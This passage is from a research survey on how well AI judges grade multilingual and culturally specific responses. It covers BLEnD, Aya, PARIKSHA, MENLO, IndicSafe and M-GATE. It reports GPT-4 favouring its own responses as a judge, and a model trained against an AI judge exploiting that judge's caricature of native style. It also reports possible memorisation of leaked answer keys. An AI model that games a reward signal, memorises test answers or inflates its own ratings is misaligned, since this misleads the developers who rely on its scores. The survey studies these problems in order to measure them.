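corrected score = original score + (100 − original score) × share of points earned

For Ethiopia, this gives 25.9 + 74.1 × 0.279, or about 47%.

| Place | GPT-4's original score | Points earned by rejected answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 82.8% | 82.5% | 97% |
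| United States | 83.2% | 66.7% | 94% |
| South Korea | 81.0% | 50.4% | 91% |
| North Korea | 49.3% | 38.3% | 69% |
| Northern Nigeria | 45.9% | 36.3% | 66% |
| Ethiopia | 25.9% | 27.9% | 47% |

The difference between the United States and Ethiopia shrinks from 57 points to 48, so most of it is real. But the corrected scores are probably too high. Agreeing that an answer is plausible is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and nobody reviewed the answers that the program had accepted, some of which may have been lucky.

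The reviewers also labelled what was wrong with each answer, which a matching program can't do. They marked 48% of the answers for Ethiopia as stereotypical. GPT-4 had answered most of the questions about food with injera, the national flatbread. For Assam, it repeatedly mentioned the festival of Bihu and made up a sports competition called the Bihu Tournament. For West Java, it suggested a traditional local sweet for Valentine's Day, although people there give chocolate, as they do elsewhere.

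Other answers reflected the customs, language or calendar of other countries. Asked what Indonesians put up in front of a house after a death in the family, GPT-4's answer was a flag at half mast, but the custom is a yellow flag. Reviewers found unnatural language in 18% of the North Korean answers, because GPT-4 had used words and spellings found only in the South. Some Azerbaijani questions got replies in Turkish. In Persian, GPT-4 nearly always gave dates in the Gregorian calendar, though Iranians use the Solar Hijri calendar. Most of those dates were correct once converted, so a reviewer checking only the facts might have accepted them.

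The stereotypes are particularly relevant to AI judges because a judge that associates Ethiopia with injera as strongly as the model it is judging will probably find injera a reasonable answer to most questions about Ethiopian food. BLEnD's answer key exposes this when the true answer is something else, but it can also mark a stereotypical answer correct. Almost all of GPT-4's stereotypical answers about Algerian food included couscous, which is also the top answer to the mistranslated question about street food.

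### How much five people can settle

On average, 3.16 out of five annotators gave the most common answer to a BLEnD question, which Myung and colleagues report as 63.2% agreement. This figure is not corrected for chance and does not measure the accuracy of the answer key. Each annotator could give up to three answers, so two answers to the same question can both have five votes, as Lunar New Year and the harvest festival Chuseok do in the question about holidays on which South Korean families gather.

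Disagreement about street food is not an error, either. Five people from one country may simply like different things. But it does mean that a key built from five people will be incomplete. If a share *p* of the population would mention a particular answer, the probability that none of five randomly chosen people mentions it is

(1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>

With five annotators, an answer that half the population would give is missing 3% of the time, compared with 33% for one that a fifth would give and 59% for one that a tenth would give. BLEnD should therefore capture most majority habits but miss many minority ones, which helps explain why native speakers accepted so many of the rejected answers. The problem is worse when all five annotators come from the same town, as sometimes happened.

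The answer key is also weakest for Northern Nigeria, one of the places where models perform worst. Agreement was lowest there (2.78 votes out of five) and highest in South Korea (3.50). Northern Nigerian annotators also said "I don't know" most often, almost twice per question. Some of the templates may not suit life in the region.

When a researcher uses BLEnD to check an AI judge, the vote counts are more useful than the match rule. All five Azerbaijanis named doner kebab as a street food, so a judge that marks it wrong is almost certainly mistaken. But only one American named tacos, so a judge that rejects that answer is disagreeing with just one person. Keeping only the questions on which four or five people agreed would give a smaller but much more reliable test.

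BLEnD does not test judges directly, though. Its short-answer questions require a model to produce an answer, while a judge only has to recognise one. Its multiple-choice questions are closer to that task. GPT-4 got 94% of them right for the UK and 67% for Ethiopia, where guessing would get 25%. These scores probably overstate how well it would judge, because the wrong options are habits from other countries. A model's false claim about Ethiopia is more likely to involve injera than tacos, and injera is much harder for a judge to dismiss.

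### Newer models on the same questions

In 2026, BLEnD became the basis of a competition at SemEval, an annual event in which many teams attempt the same language task. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (*SemEval-2026 Task 7*, 2026) added 17 language-region combinations, including Irish, Basque, Moroccan Arabic and Sri Lankan Tamil. They translated or adapted the existing questions and recruited at least five native speakers for each combination to answer them.

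On the new short-answer questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5%, ranging from 85.2% for Singapore in English to 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic. The top-ranked team, king001, also averaged 59.5%, using GPT-5.2 with passages retrieved from a document store. The organisers required an exact match after normalising word forms, which is stricter than looking for an accepted answer anywhere in the reply, so these scores can't be compared with those from 2024.

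Scores still depend on the language of the question. On questions about Ireland, GPT-4.1 scored 41.0% in Irish and 60.0% in English, and on questions about Morocco it scored 31.2% in Arabic and 43.4% in English. For France and Japan, it did 11 to 12 points better in the local language. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% and the best team 94.8%, so these questions are now too easy to be much use.

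It is hard to tell how much of the missing 40 points on the short answers is due to a lack of knowledge. When one team, GUIR, asked people to rate its system's Persian answers, they gave it a score 18 points higher than the matching program did. The program had missed some correct answers because Persian words take many forms. Giving the same test to native speakers who had not helped to write the answer key would show how high local people score.

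A language model that judged whether two answers mean the same thing would avoid many of these false rejections. But Ousidhoum and colleagues chose not to use automatic measures of similarity in meaning, because answers with similar meanings can still be wrong. If people somewhere have a croissant for breakfast, "cake" or "bread" is not correct. An AI judge that doesn't know the local breakfast might accept "cake", so the scores would depend on the judge's own knowledge of the culture, which is what the benchmark is meant to test.

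### What happens when the answers are public

The original BLEnD answers have been online since 2024, and some of the competition's systems did suspiciously well on them. The table below compares the new questions with 15 of the older question sets, which cover nine of the original places. (Questions about China in Chinese and in English count as two sets.)

| System | Average on 15 older sets | Average on the new sets |
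|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| K-NLPers (several models debating) | 56.9% | 55.1% |
| king001 (GPT-5.2 with document search) | 98.6% | 59.5% |

GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both, so the older sets are not simply easier. King001's system also scored 97.8% on Ethiopia in both Amharic and English, whereas GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% in Amharic and 42.2% in English. A system with access to the answer key could do equally well in both languages, but one that had learned about Ethiopia from ordinary text would be unlikely to.

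Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that GPT-5 and Gemini were trained on the older version of BLEnD, but they have not shown this. King001's document store could also have contained the published answers. If either happened, the result does not measure how well the system knows daily life in these places.

Leaked answers harm a check on AI judges more than they harm a ranking of models. A judge that has memorised BLEnD will agree with the native speakers on these 500 questions and look trustworthy, even if it has learned nothing else. A developer who then relied on it to grade free-form responses about Ethiopia would be worse off than one who had never run the check.

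Comparing old and new questions is an inexpensive way to detect this. It requires a second answer key, collected later from similar people by the same method, and a model that shows no sudden jump, like GPT-4.1 here, to confirm that the old and new questions are about equally hard. But the new answers are now online too, so they will also lose their value. A lasting check needs a private answer key or a steady supply of new questions.

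### Questions that start from one culture

The 17 new sets contain local answers to questions that other people chose. Nobody in Ireland, for example, chose the questions about Ireland. Because the same questions are used everywhere, they sometimes don't fit. BLEnD included a question about Halloween food for countries that barely celebrate Halloween, and GPT-4 answered that Greeks eat pumpkin pie. Questions that only a Greek would think of asking are missing, because the researchers removed anything tied to a single country.

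For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote questions by hand to test everyday reasoning, covering 141 language varieties in total. They wrote one part separately for each language, and over half of its questions involve local food, customs or traditions. For a second part, they translated questions with little cultural content into 131 varieties.

The leading models of 2025 did well overall but worse in low-resource languages, with a gap in accuracy of up to 68% between languages on the translated questions. The content of those questions hardly changes from one language to the next, so missing local knowledge can't explain much of the gap. The remaining explanations are the models' command of the language and perhaps the quality of the translations. A weak command of the language could also cause an AI judge to fail, even when the response it is grading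 has nothing to do with local culture.

The separately written questions are better for finding gaps in cultural knowledge but worse for comparing countries, since a low score may just mean that one group wrote harder questions. The question writers were also researchers, who may not know or care about the same things as their neighbours.

### What the Aya project collected

Aya was a year-long volunteer project led by Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, describe how 2,997 people from 119 countries registered on its website. They could write a prompt and a response from scratch, edit an existing pair, or rate other people's work with a thumbs up or down. The project's outputs differ greatly in how much of them people wrote:

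| Part | Size | Languages | Where the text came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset | 204,114 examples | 65 | Fluent speakers wrote or edited all of it |
| Aya Collection | 513 million examples | 114 | Mostly templates and machine translation |
| Evaluation suite, original | 250 prompts per language | 7 | Fluent speakers wrote the prompts |
| Evaluation suite, translated | 200 prompts per language | 101 | Machine translation from English |
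| Evaluation suite, corrected | 200 prompts per language | 6 | Professionals corrected the machine translation |

Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the dataset's examples from scratch. Another 43,641 are edited versions of those, and the remaining 21,629 are corrections to material from older datasets.

The human-written dataset makes up only about 0.04% of the Aya collection. To build the rest, fluent speakers wrote instruction templates, which software filled with entries from 44 existing datasets. The team also ran 19 datasets through a translation model, but left out two of the outputs, Minangkabau in Arabic script and Standard Arabic in Latin script, because they had serious errors. The collection may well be good for training models, but it is not a sample of how native speakers write, and a check based on it would partly compare one machine's output with another's.

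The volunteers differed from the participants in PRISM. Asian languages received 58.8% of all contributions, African languages 27.4%, and languages from Europe, Latin America and everywhere else 13.8%. Of the registered users, 68.1% were men and 28.5% women, and over two thirds were between 18 and 35. The dataset therefore covers languages that other projects neglect well, but has little from older people, who may know most about local customs, though a few contributors wrote examples with their grandparents.

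Participation also varied widely between languages, with 14,597 examples in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. The median language had 15 contributors, but in 12 languages the five most active people produced everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. Any misconceptions or odd phrasing from that person therefore represent the whole language in the dataset. Volunteers had to be fluent but did not have to be native speakers, and 95 of the 130 people who contributed in English spoke it as a second language.

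Volunteers checked quality by reviewing each other's work. They approved about 81% of the examples that other volunteers had written from scratch, compared with about 50% for xP3, an older collection made largely with templates. This is decent evidence that fluent speakers prefer text written by people, although the raters belonged to the same project and may have recognised its style. This peer review also needs at least two active people per language, which Zulu and Sindhi did not have.

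Halfway through the Aya project, the organisers introduced a quality score and encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and responses became noticeably longer. Edited responses were on average 25% longer than the originals, and volunteers were somewhat more likely to approve long examples (a correlation of 0.27). This policy is sensible for training a model to write at length, but it is a drawback when the responses are used to check AI judges, because treating them as examples of good writing would reinforce the judges' preference for length.

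### Which prompts need a judge

Some of Aya's examples have a definite answer. A Persian speaker asked how many nests there are in the pigeon tower at Meybod, and the response is four thousand. A program could check a model's answer to this question in much the same way as it checks answers in BLEnD. Other examples are open-ended. An Igbo speaker asked how the Igbo celebrate the new yam festival, and the response describes the end of the farming season, thanksgiving, feasting, dancing and the sharing of new yams. Counting the words a model's answer shares with this response would be an unreliable check, because a good account could share few of them and a bad one nearly all.

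Singh and colleagues built the evaluation suite for open-ended responses like these. Its original prompts are a random selection from the dataset in English, Portuguese, Simplified Chinese, Standard Arabic, Telugu, Turkish and Yoruba. An AI judge usually grades the quality of each response, in which case the native speaker's part ends before the grading starts.

Prompts from native speakers are still useful because, like those in PRISM, they cover subjects that might never appear in prompts written by a model. In Telugu, for instance, volunteers included as many *sathakams*, a traditional kind of poem taught in schools, as they could find. But if the model and its judge both handle sathakams poorly, a bad poem can get a high mark. The judge can compare the poem with the volunteer's own response, but this only helps it check facts that the response mentions.

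The translated prompts are even less suited to finding cultural errors. They come from Dolly, a set of English instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks. Reviewers excluded prompts that depended on a particular culture or place, so that the rest would make sense everywhere. Even these can be mistranslated. One asks which is a species of fish, "bleak" or "weary", and the Spanish version offered two adjectives meaning discouraged and tired until a professional translator corrected it to name the fish. In languages without such corrections, a judge may be grading responses to a question that has no answer. Singh and colleagues advise researchers to report results on the translated prompts alongside those from the corrected or original ones.

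| | BLEnD's short-answer questions | Aya's original test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Questions and about five people's answers | A prompt and one person's response |
| How a model gets its score | A program looks for a match | A person or an AI judge reads the response |
| Main risk | Correct answers missing from the key | The judge shares the model's misconceptions |
| Errors it can find | Wrong facts about everyday habits | Any kind, if the reader knows enough |
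| Effect of publication | Models can memorise the answers | Models can learn from the example responses |

The two kinds of material could be used together. Before using an AI judge to grade open-ended responses in Amharic, a developer could give it BLEnD questions, each with one answer but no key, and ask whether the answer is right. Some answers would be ones that four or five Ethiopians gave. Others would be wrong answers from GPT-4 that native speakers had labelled as stereotypes, since these are the errors a judge is most likely to share. A judge that accepted injera every time would fail before it graded any open-ended responses. One that passed would have shown some knowledge of daily life in Ethiopia, but it might still miss an insulting phrase or a clumsy sentence in a long Amharic response.

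## Studies that compare AI judges' scores with native speakers' scores

An AI judge that answers questions about Ethiopian food correctly can still misjudge Amharic text. The most direct way to check a judge is to have it and native speakers grade the same responses, and measure how often they agree. Researchers have done this since 2023, mostly with GPT models as judges, and their results look contradictory. In some studies, judges agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with one another. In others, judges were too lenient, missed invented facts or did badly in particular languages.

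### Early tests of GPT-4

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, tested GPT-4 as a judge in English and eight other languages, including Czech, Japanese and Brazilian Portuguese. Three annotators and GPT-4 each graded more than 7,300 texts on whether they sounded right to a native speaker, had good content, followed the instructions, or contained anything offensive or invented. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority 97% of the time in English, 82% in Czech and 78% in Japanese, while the annotators agreed with one another 98%, 89% and 91% of the time. GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than the annotators, and more detailed instructions made almost no difference.

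These percentages make the judge look better than it was because they include agreement by chance, which was high because most texts had the same grade on any one scale. GPT-4 also wrote the texts, so a weakness in its Japanese could have affected both the writing and the grading. Even so, testing only in English would not have revealed the weaker agreement in Japanese.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, *PARIKSHA*, in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts for each language: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One Telugu prompt asks why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. Between 12 and 20 models responded in each language. The annotators worked for Karya, a company that employs people across India, many of them from rural and marginalised communities. They made about 90,000 judgments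 on their smartphones, with three annotators judging each item. GPT-4 judged the same items.

In the pairwise task, annotators chose the better of two responses or called a tie. In the pointwise task, they graded a single response on its language, how well it followed the prompt, and whether it contained invented facts. The table gives agreement (kappa) among the annotators, then between GPT-4 and their combined verdict.

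| Task and prompts | People with one another | GPT-4 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise, cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pointwise, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Pointwise, cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In the pairwise task, people also agreed with each other less on cultural prompts, so GPT-4's agreement with them probably fell partly because the questions were harder. In the pointwise task, agreement among people hardly changed, while GPT-4's agreement with them fell by a third. The pointwise result is better evidence that GPT-4 lacked cultural knowledge, although it is based on only ten cultural prompts per language.

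GPT-4 also called fewer ties than people did. When the annotators had marked both responses as containing invented facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of comparisons, while people did so in 53%. Picking a winner is not always a mistake, because one false response can be clearer or less false than another. But Watts and colleagues read some of the comparisons and found that GPT-4 would choose between two pieces of gibberish and was easily misled by confident inventions. Training a model on those choices would reward whichever invention GPT-4 found more convincing.

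People and GPT-4 both slightly favoured longer responses, people a little more so. Neither had much position bias, as more than 90% of verdicts stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. But GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher, on average, than people ranked it, the largest rise for any of the 11 models compared.

### Grading whether a response sounds native

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 47 language varieties, treating Mexican and European Spanish, for example, as separate varieties. They wrote prompt templates in English with blanks for a country, nationality or holiday. One template asks how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering. Native speakers from each region translated the templates and filled in the blanks. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 4 Maverick generated the responses, two for each prompt.

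Each prompt tested one of four qualities: fluency (writing as well as an expert native speaker), tone (being helpful, engaging and fair), localised tone (local expressions and cultural sensitivity), or localised factuality (being true and complete for the region). At least three annotators from the region graded each response from 1 to 5. The dataset contains 6,423 pairs of responses and 81,014 annotations.

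The annotators' alpha was 0.84, which is high for something as subjective as tone. Whitehouse and colleagues had given them detailed rubrics with examples, screened out unreliable people and trained one or two experts per language to give the others feedback. This makes labels consistent, but it may teach annotators to overlook things the rubric leaves out. All three annotators could give a good grade to an expression that grates on a local reader for a reason the rubric doesn't list.

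The researchers then had eight AI judges grade the responses in 1,766 pairs, either one at a time or both together, and compared each pair's two grades to determine whether the first response had won, lost or tied. The table shows how often four of the judges matched the human labels. Random guessing would match them a third of the time.

| Judge | One response at a time | One at a time, with three graded examples | Both together |
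|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 59.2% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 39.4% | 57.1% |

Seeing both responses helped every judge, and far more than graded examples did. It also improved the grades themselves. GPT-4.1's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives all five grades equal weight, rose from 32.2 to 38.5. The rubrics helped mainly when a judge saw one response at a time, adding 4.3 points of macro-F1 on average, compared with about 1 point when it saw both. A second response and a rubric seem to help in a similar way, since either gives the judge something to compare a response with.

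Because even the best of these judges fell short of the human annotators, the researchers trained their own on about 4,400 of the remaining pairs. They used reinforcement learning, in which the judge reasoned, graded both responses and earned 1 point for each exact grade, half a point for each grade that was off by one, and another point for putting the two responses in the right order. Half points lowered accuracy when there was no bonus for the right order. A small Qwen judge trained that way got 51% of outcomes right, compared with 58% when only exact grades earned points. Half points probably encouraged the judge to give both responses middling grades, which don't separate a good response from a bad one.

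The best trained judge, built on Llama 4 Scout, got 62.6% of outcomes right, up from 56.3% before training and ahead of GPT-4.1. Whitehouse and colleagues report that its agreement with the human labels was comparable to that of human annotators, even though it got a different outcome in more than a third of pairs. This is possible because two responses are often close in quality, and a difference of one grade then decides the winner.

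Training helped least with local facts. Before training, the small Qwen judge had a macro-F1 of 43.1 on tone and 22.5 on localised factuality. Training it on factuality alone added 0.6 points to the factuality score, and training it on all four qualities together either did not help or made it worse. A few thousand grades can teach a judge what annotators consider polite but not the customs of 47 places, so the researchers suggest giving judges access to search.

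After training, the small Qwen judge's accuracy also varied by language, from 82.1% of outcomes in Turkish to 37.9% in Bengali. Bengali was also the language in which GPT-4's model rankings matched people's least in PARIKSHA. There were only about 38 test pairs per language variety, so the order of the languages in between means little. A judge trained only on the English human labels did worse than one trained on labels from many languages.

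### What happened when a judge trained a model

A judge that agrees with people on existing responses may stop agreeing once a model is trained to get high grades from it. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this by using their small Qwen judge as the reward model for another copy of Qwen3-4B. For each of 3,000 prompts, the model wrote eight responses, the judge graded them in pairs, and training favoured the responses with the highest average grades. The researchers left out localised factuality because the judge was so poor at grading it.

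Three other AI judges then compared the model before and after training in all 47 language varieties. The gains they measured on the five-point scale were 0.78, 0.85 and 1.16 points, the largest from GPT-4.1. Native speakers compared the two versions in ten of the better-resourced varieties, where the trained Llama judge's results could be compared directly with theirs.

| | Before training | After training | Gain | New version won | New version lost |
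|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 | 70% | 10% |
| Native speakers | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 | 56% | 35% |

The judge was useful because it correctly showed that the model had improved, but its estimate of the gain was 0.50 points higher than the native speakers' (the paper's introduction gives 0.6). It also missed most of the cases in which the new version was worse. A developer relying on it would have believed that training had made one response in ten worse, when people preferred the old version in more than one in three.

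Before training, the judge and the native speakers gave the model almost identical average grades, so a validation study at that point would have found nothing wrong with the judge's averages. The gap appeared only after the model had learned from a similar judge that was trained on the same annotations. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges reward a caricature of native style. If so, the model learned to exaggerate the features that judges score as local. The gap after training is a good reason to collect new human grades after each round of training instead of validating a judge once. However, the experiment covers only one small model and ten varieties, and it did not compare judges' grades with native speakers' grades in the languages where judges are likely to be weakest.

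### Safety labels in Indian languages, Korean, Chinese and Igbo

AI judges have done better at labelling responses as safe or unsafe. For *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), native speakers translated 500 English prompts into 12 South Asian languages. The prompts covered topics such as caste, religion and false health advice, and a quarter were harmless. Ten models produced 60,000 responses, and GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of the responses.

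The average kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64, close to the 0.67 among the annotators. GPT-4o's kappa with the annotators ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, and from 0.56 for deliberately tricky prompts to 0.71 for requests for harmful instructions. Some of the disagreement may come from the guidelines rather than from language. They counted an appropriate refusal as safe but also had a separate label for refusals, so two careful readers could label the same response differently.

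The annotators were employees with instructions to use Google Translate if they needed it. Anyone who did so may have been judging an English machine translation of an Odia response, which would hide clumsy or insulting wording from the annotator as well as the AI judge. The 0.64 figure is decent evidence that GPT-4o can follow the same safety guidelines as bilingual employees, but weaker evidence that it detects what an Odia speaker would notice.

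A judge with a respectable kappa can also miss many unsafe responses. In a sample of 400 responses, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe responses safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. In the full set, GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of responses unsafe. If it did the same in the sample, it flagged about 75 responses, about 60 of them correctly. By this rough estimate, it missed about a third of the 93 or so unsafe responses.

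In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how much helpfulness models lose through safety training. GPT-5-mini compared responses from a safety-trained model with those from a version that the researchers had altered to remove its tendency to refuse. To check the judge, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs. Kappa between speaker and judge was 0.657 for English, 0.627 for Korean and 0.646 for Chinese. When neither called a tie, they picked the same winner 88–93% of the time.

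With 100 pairs, a kappa of 0.65 has a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so the test could have missed a moderate drop in agreement in Korean. Because there was only one person per language, we can't tell whether the remaining disagreement comes from the judge or from that person's tastes. The study also used the judge in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai without comparing it with a native speaker.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write articles about false claims. The judge's task was simpler still, since it only had to decide whether a model had complied or refused. The researchers collected the claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and translated the prompts into eight languages, and a native speaker of each language labelled the responses. As judges, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o each gave the same label as the native speaker about 90% of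 the time. Agreement was above 85% in most languages but notably lower and more variable in Igbo.

Even 90% is weak evidence that a judge can recognise refusals. When the researchers asked Llama for these articles in Nepali, it complied more than 97% of the time, so a judge that always answered "complied" would have beaten 90% on those responses. A chance-corrected figure would show how well the judges recognised refusals. The weakness in Igbo is more worrying because the task is so easy, and a judge that can't do it reliably is unlikely to grade an Igbo response's tone or accuracy well. Khan and colleagues nevertheless used Llama to label 669,280 of its own responses, an eighth of them in Igbo.

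### Judging a translation without reading the language

The benchmark *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) has its AI judges work in English, which avoids the problem of judges that read a language poorly. A model translates an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare the result with the original and grade from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists, all native English speakers, also graded 300 of these round trips, which covered 12 languages ranging from German to Dzongkha.

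The three judges' average grade correlated with the linguists' average grade at 0.78. The correlation was 0.78 for low-resource languages and 0.80 for high-resource ones. These judges were on average 0.21 points stricter than people, whereas GPT-4 was lenient in the early studies. They also barely favoured models from their own companies.

This is good evidence for the method, but it doesn't show that judges can read low-resource languages, because neither the judges nor the linguists saw the Dzongkha. A stilted or rude translation can come back as good English, particularly when the same model translates in both directions. The 0.78 correlation may also be higher than it would be in everyday use. Burkert and colleagues chose equal numbers of bad, middling and good round trips, and raters' scores correlate more strongly when quality varies widely than when most items are good.

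The benchmark's other task does require models to read each language. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages and asked models whether each one was correct. Half the sentences contained a kind of grammatical error that doesn't exist in English. Four of five models accepted a Khmer sentence about buying two sets of clothes that used the wrong counting word for clothing. The best of more than 50 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' most common mistake was accepting incorrect sentences.

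The sentences were meant to be hard. At least two of five test models had misjudged each one, and the final set contains the hardest for each language, so the low scores don't mean that models misjudge ordinary text this badly. But the results also show that different models share errors. A Qwen model that wasn't used to choose the sentences scored −0.34, well below chance. If models made their grammatical errors independently, this one would not have so consistently misjudged sentences that other companies' models had got wrong. An AI judge checking another model's grammar would probably miss many of the same mistakes.

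### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

In the round-trip test, the average correlation between grades was 0.83 for two AI judges, 0.71 for two linguists, and about 0.65 for a judge and a linguist. The AI judges may agree more with each other because they share errors, as many of the models compared earlier did. Or their grades may be less noisy, because a person grading 300 sentences gets tired and changes standards, while a model applies the rubric much more steadily.

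The three correlations together show that noise can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that judges and linguists all respond to the same underlying quality, and that everything else in their grades is independent random error. The correlation between a judge and a linguist should then be

√(0.83 × 0.71) ≈ 0.77

which lies between the figures for the two groups. The actual figure of 0.65 is lower than both. Either the judges have something in common that the linguists lack, or the linguists have something in common that the judges lack.

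The judges may differ from the linguists without being wrong. They may have followed the rubric's wording more closely, or the linguists may all have forgiven a kind of loss that the rubric penalises. A shared ignorance of Dzongkha can't explain the difference, because everyone was comparing English with English. New annotators could help settle the matter by grading the sentences on which all three judges differed from all three linguists, without knowing who gave which grade.

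By the same reasoning, even an unlimited number of AI judges of the same kind would raise the correlation with the three linguists' average by only about 0.03. Averaging removes the errors judges make independently but not the errors they share. A high correlation among AI judges is therefore a poor substitute for human grades, even when it is higher than the correlation among people.

### Why the results differ

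The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | What the judge decided | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hada and colleagues | Grades on five scales | 78–97% by language | 89–98% |
| Watts and colleagues | Better of two responses | kappa 0.49 | kappa 0.54 |
| Watts and colleagues | Grades for one response | kappa 0.31 | kappa 0.49 |
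| Whitehouse and colleagues | Grades for two responses | 59% of outcomes (GPT-4.1) | alpha 0.84 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | One of four safety labels | kappa 0.64 | kappa 0.67 |
| Yoon and colleagues | More helpful of two responses | kappa 0.63–0.66 | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | Complied or refused | About 90% | 97% |
| Burkert and colleagues | How much meaning survived | correlation 0.65 | correlation 0.71 |

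An AI judge looks much better when its verdicts are averaged over many comparisons. In Marathi, GPT-4's agreement with people on single comparisons was among the lowest of the ten languages that Watts and colleagues studied, but its ranking of the 12 Marathi models was among the closest to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Each model took part in at least 220 comparisons, so random errors mostly cancelled out. A developer could have used this judge to find the best model in Marathi, but not to catch individual bad responses or to train a model on single verdicts. Averaging also does not remove an error that always favours the same model, such as GPT-4's bias towards its own responses.

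Some studies average only the human scores, which also favors the judge. Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the combined verdict of three annotators, but compared the annotators with one another individually. A combined verdict varies less than one person's, so a judge as good as a typical annotator should agree with it more often than two annotators agree with each other. GPT-4's agreement was lower (0.49, against 0.54 between annotators), so it was further behind the annotators than the difference between these figures suggests. A fairer comparison would leave out each annotator in turn and measure how well that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators.

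The knowledge a task requires affects how well AI judges perform at least as much as the language does. Judges need little local knowledge to recognise a refusal, and not much more to recognise a request for a weapon. In IndicSafe, they were weaker on caste and political manipulation than on harmful instructions, and in MENLO they were weaker on local facts than on tone. Most of the favourable results come from tasks that a well-informed outsider could do in translation, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge would notice a wrong detail in a wedding ceremony.

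Agreement among annotators also limits how closely a judge can match them. When annotators reach a kappa of only 0.54, many of the judge's apparent errors may be differences of opinion. MENLO's annotators agreed closely, so most of GPT-4.1's disagreements with them were probably errors. MENLO's less favorable figures are therefore more informative than a kappa of 0.64 from a study whose annotators reached only 0.67 among themselves.

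### How researchers check their judges in practice

Many researchers who use AI judges in other languages check them less thoroughly than this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, the survey that found only 33 relevant papers among 650, reports that 26 of the 33 used one of OpenAI's GPT models as a judge. Only one combined the verdicts of several judges into a final label. The literature as a whole therefore depends heavily on one company's models. The survey also criticises researchers for trusting judges too readily, citing a 2026 study that used one to audit people's translations into low-resource languages. That study reversed the check by treating the model as the authority on languages that the translators know better.

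Many of the papers compared their judge with human labels, but the survey counts any paper that did so in at least one language. A judge that matched human labels in German would count even if the researchers then used it in Yoruba. The survey instead focuses on whether researchers validated the judge in the languages they used it for, whether low-resource languages had their own human check, and whether the study relied on a single general-purpose judge. Yoon and colleagues checked three of their six languages. Khan and colleagues checked all eight of theirs but kept using the judge in the language where it performed worst.

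Researchers also need to repeat the check when they change judges. Burkert and colleagues plan to adopt a new judge only if it agrees with human annotators and with the judges they are keeping. The human comparison is a sensible safeguard, but requiring agreement with the existing judges could favour a new judge that makes the same mistakes.

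## Studies in which native readers mark the errors

A native speaker's score of 3 out of 5, as in MENLO, doesn't show what is wrong with a response. An AI judge could give the same score for an unrelated reason and still count as agreeing. Some researchers therefore ask native readers to highlight each passage that seems wrong and explain the problem. They can then give an AI judge the same task and see which errors it misses.

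### Thick and thin errors

Thin cultural errors are checkable mistakes of fact or grammar. Thick errors are wrong connotations, poor fit or missing context that a local reader notices, even if every statement in the text is true.

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to assess generated images of their own cultures. The title draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink records only that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the wink meant, for instance that it was a signal between conspirators or a parody of one. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description a way of studying cultures, and the paper applies the idea to AI.

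Some of the participants' complaints were about facts, such as the wrong shape for Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower, but many were not. A Pakistani participant objected to women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, because women go there to protest. Others disliked that every Pakistani man had a beard. Participants often struggled to explain what was wrong and said things like "there's a vibe", which is hard to turn into a rubric for an AI judge. They also disagreed with one another. One wanted some pictures of women in Western clothes, while another thought these would show only a small minority.

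*JuICE* (2026) applies the distinction to text. In one of its examples, a story set in Bangladesh puts a character in a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. In another, a story set in Indonesia uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Nothing in either story is impossible. The benchmark sorts such errors into seven main types:

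| Type of error | Thin or thick | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit language error | Thin | The Indonesian word for soybeans, used for soy milk |
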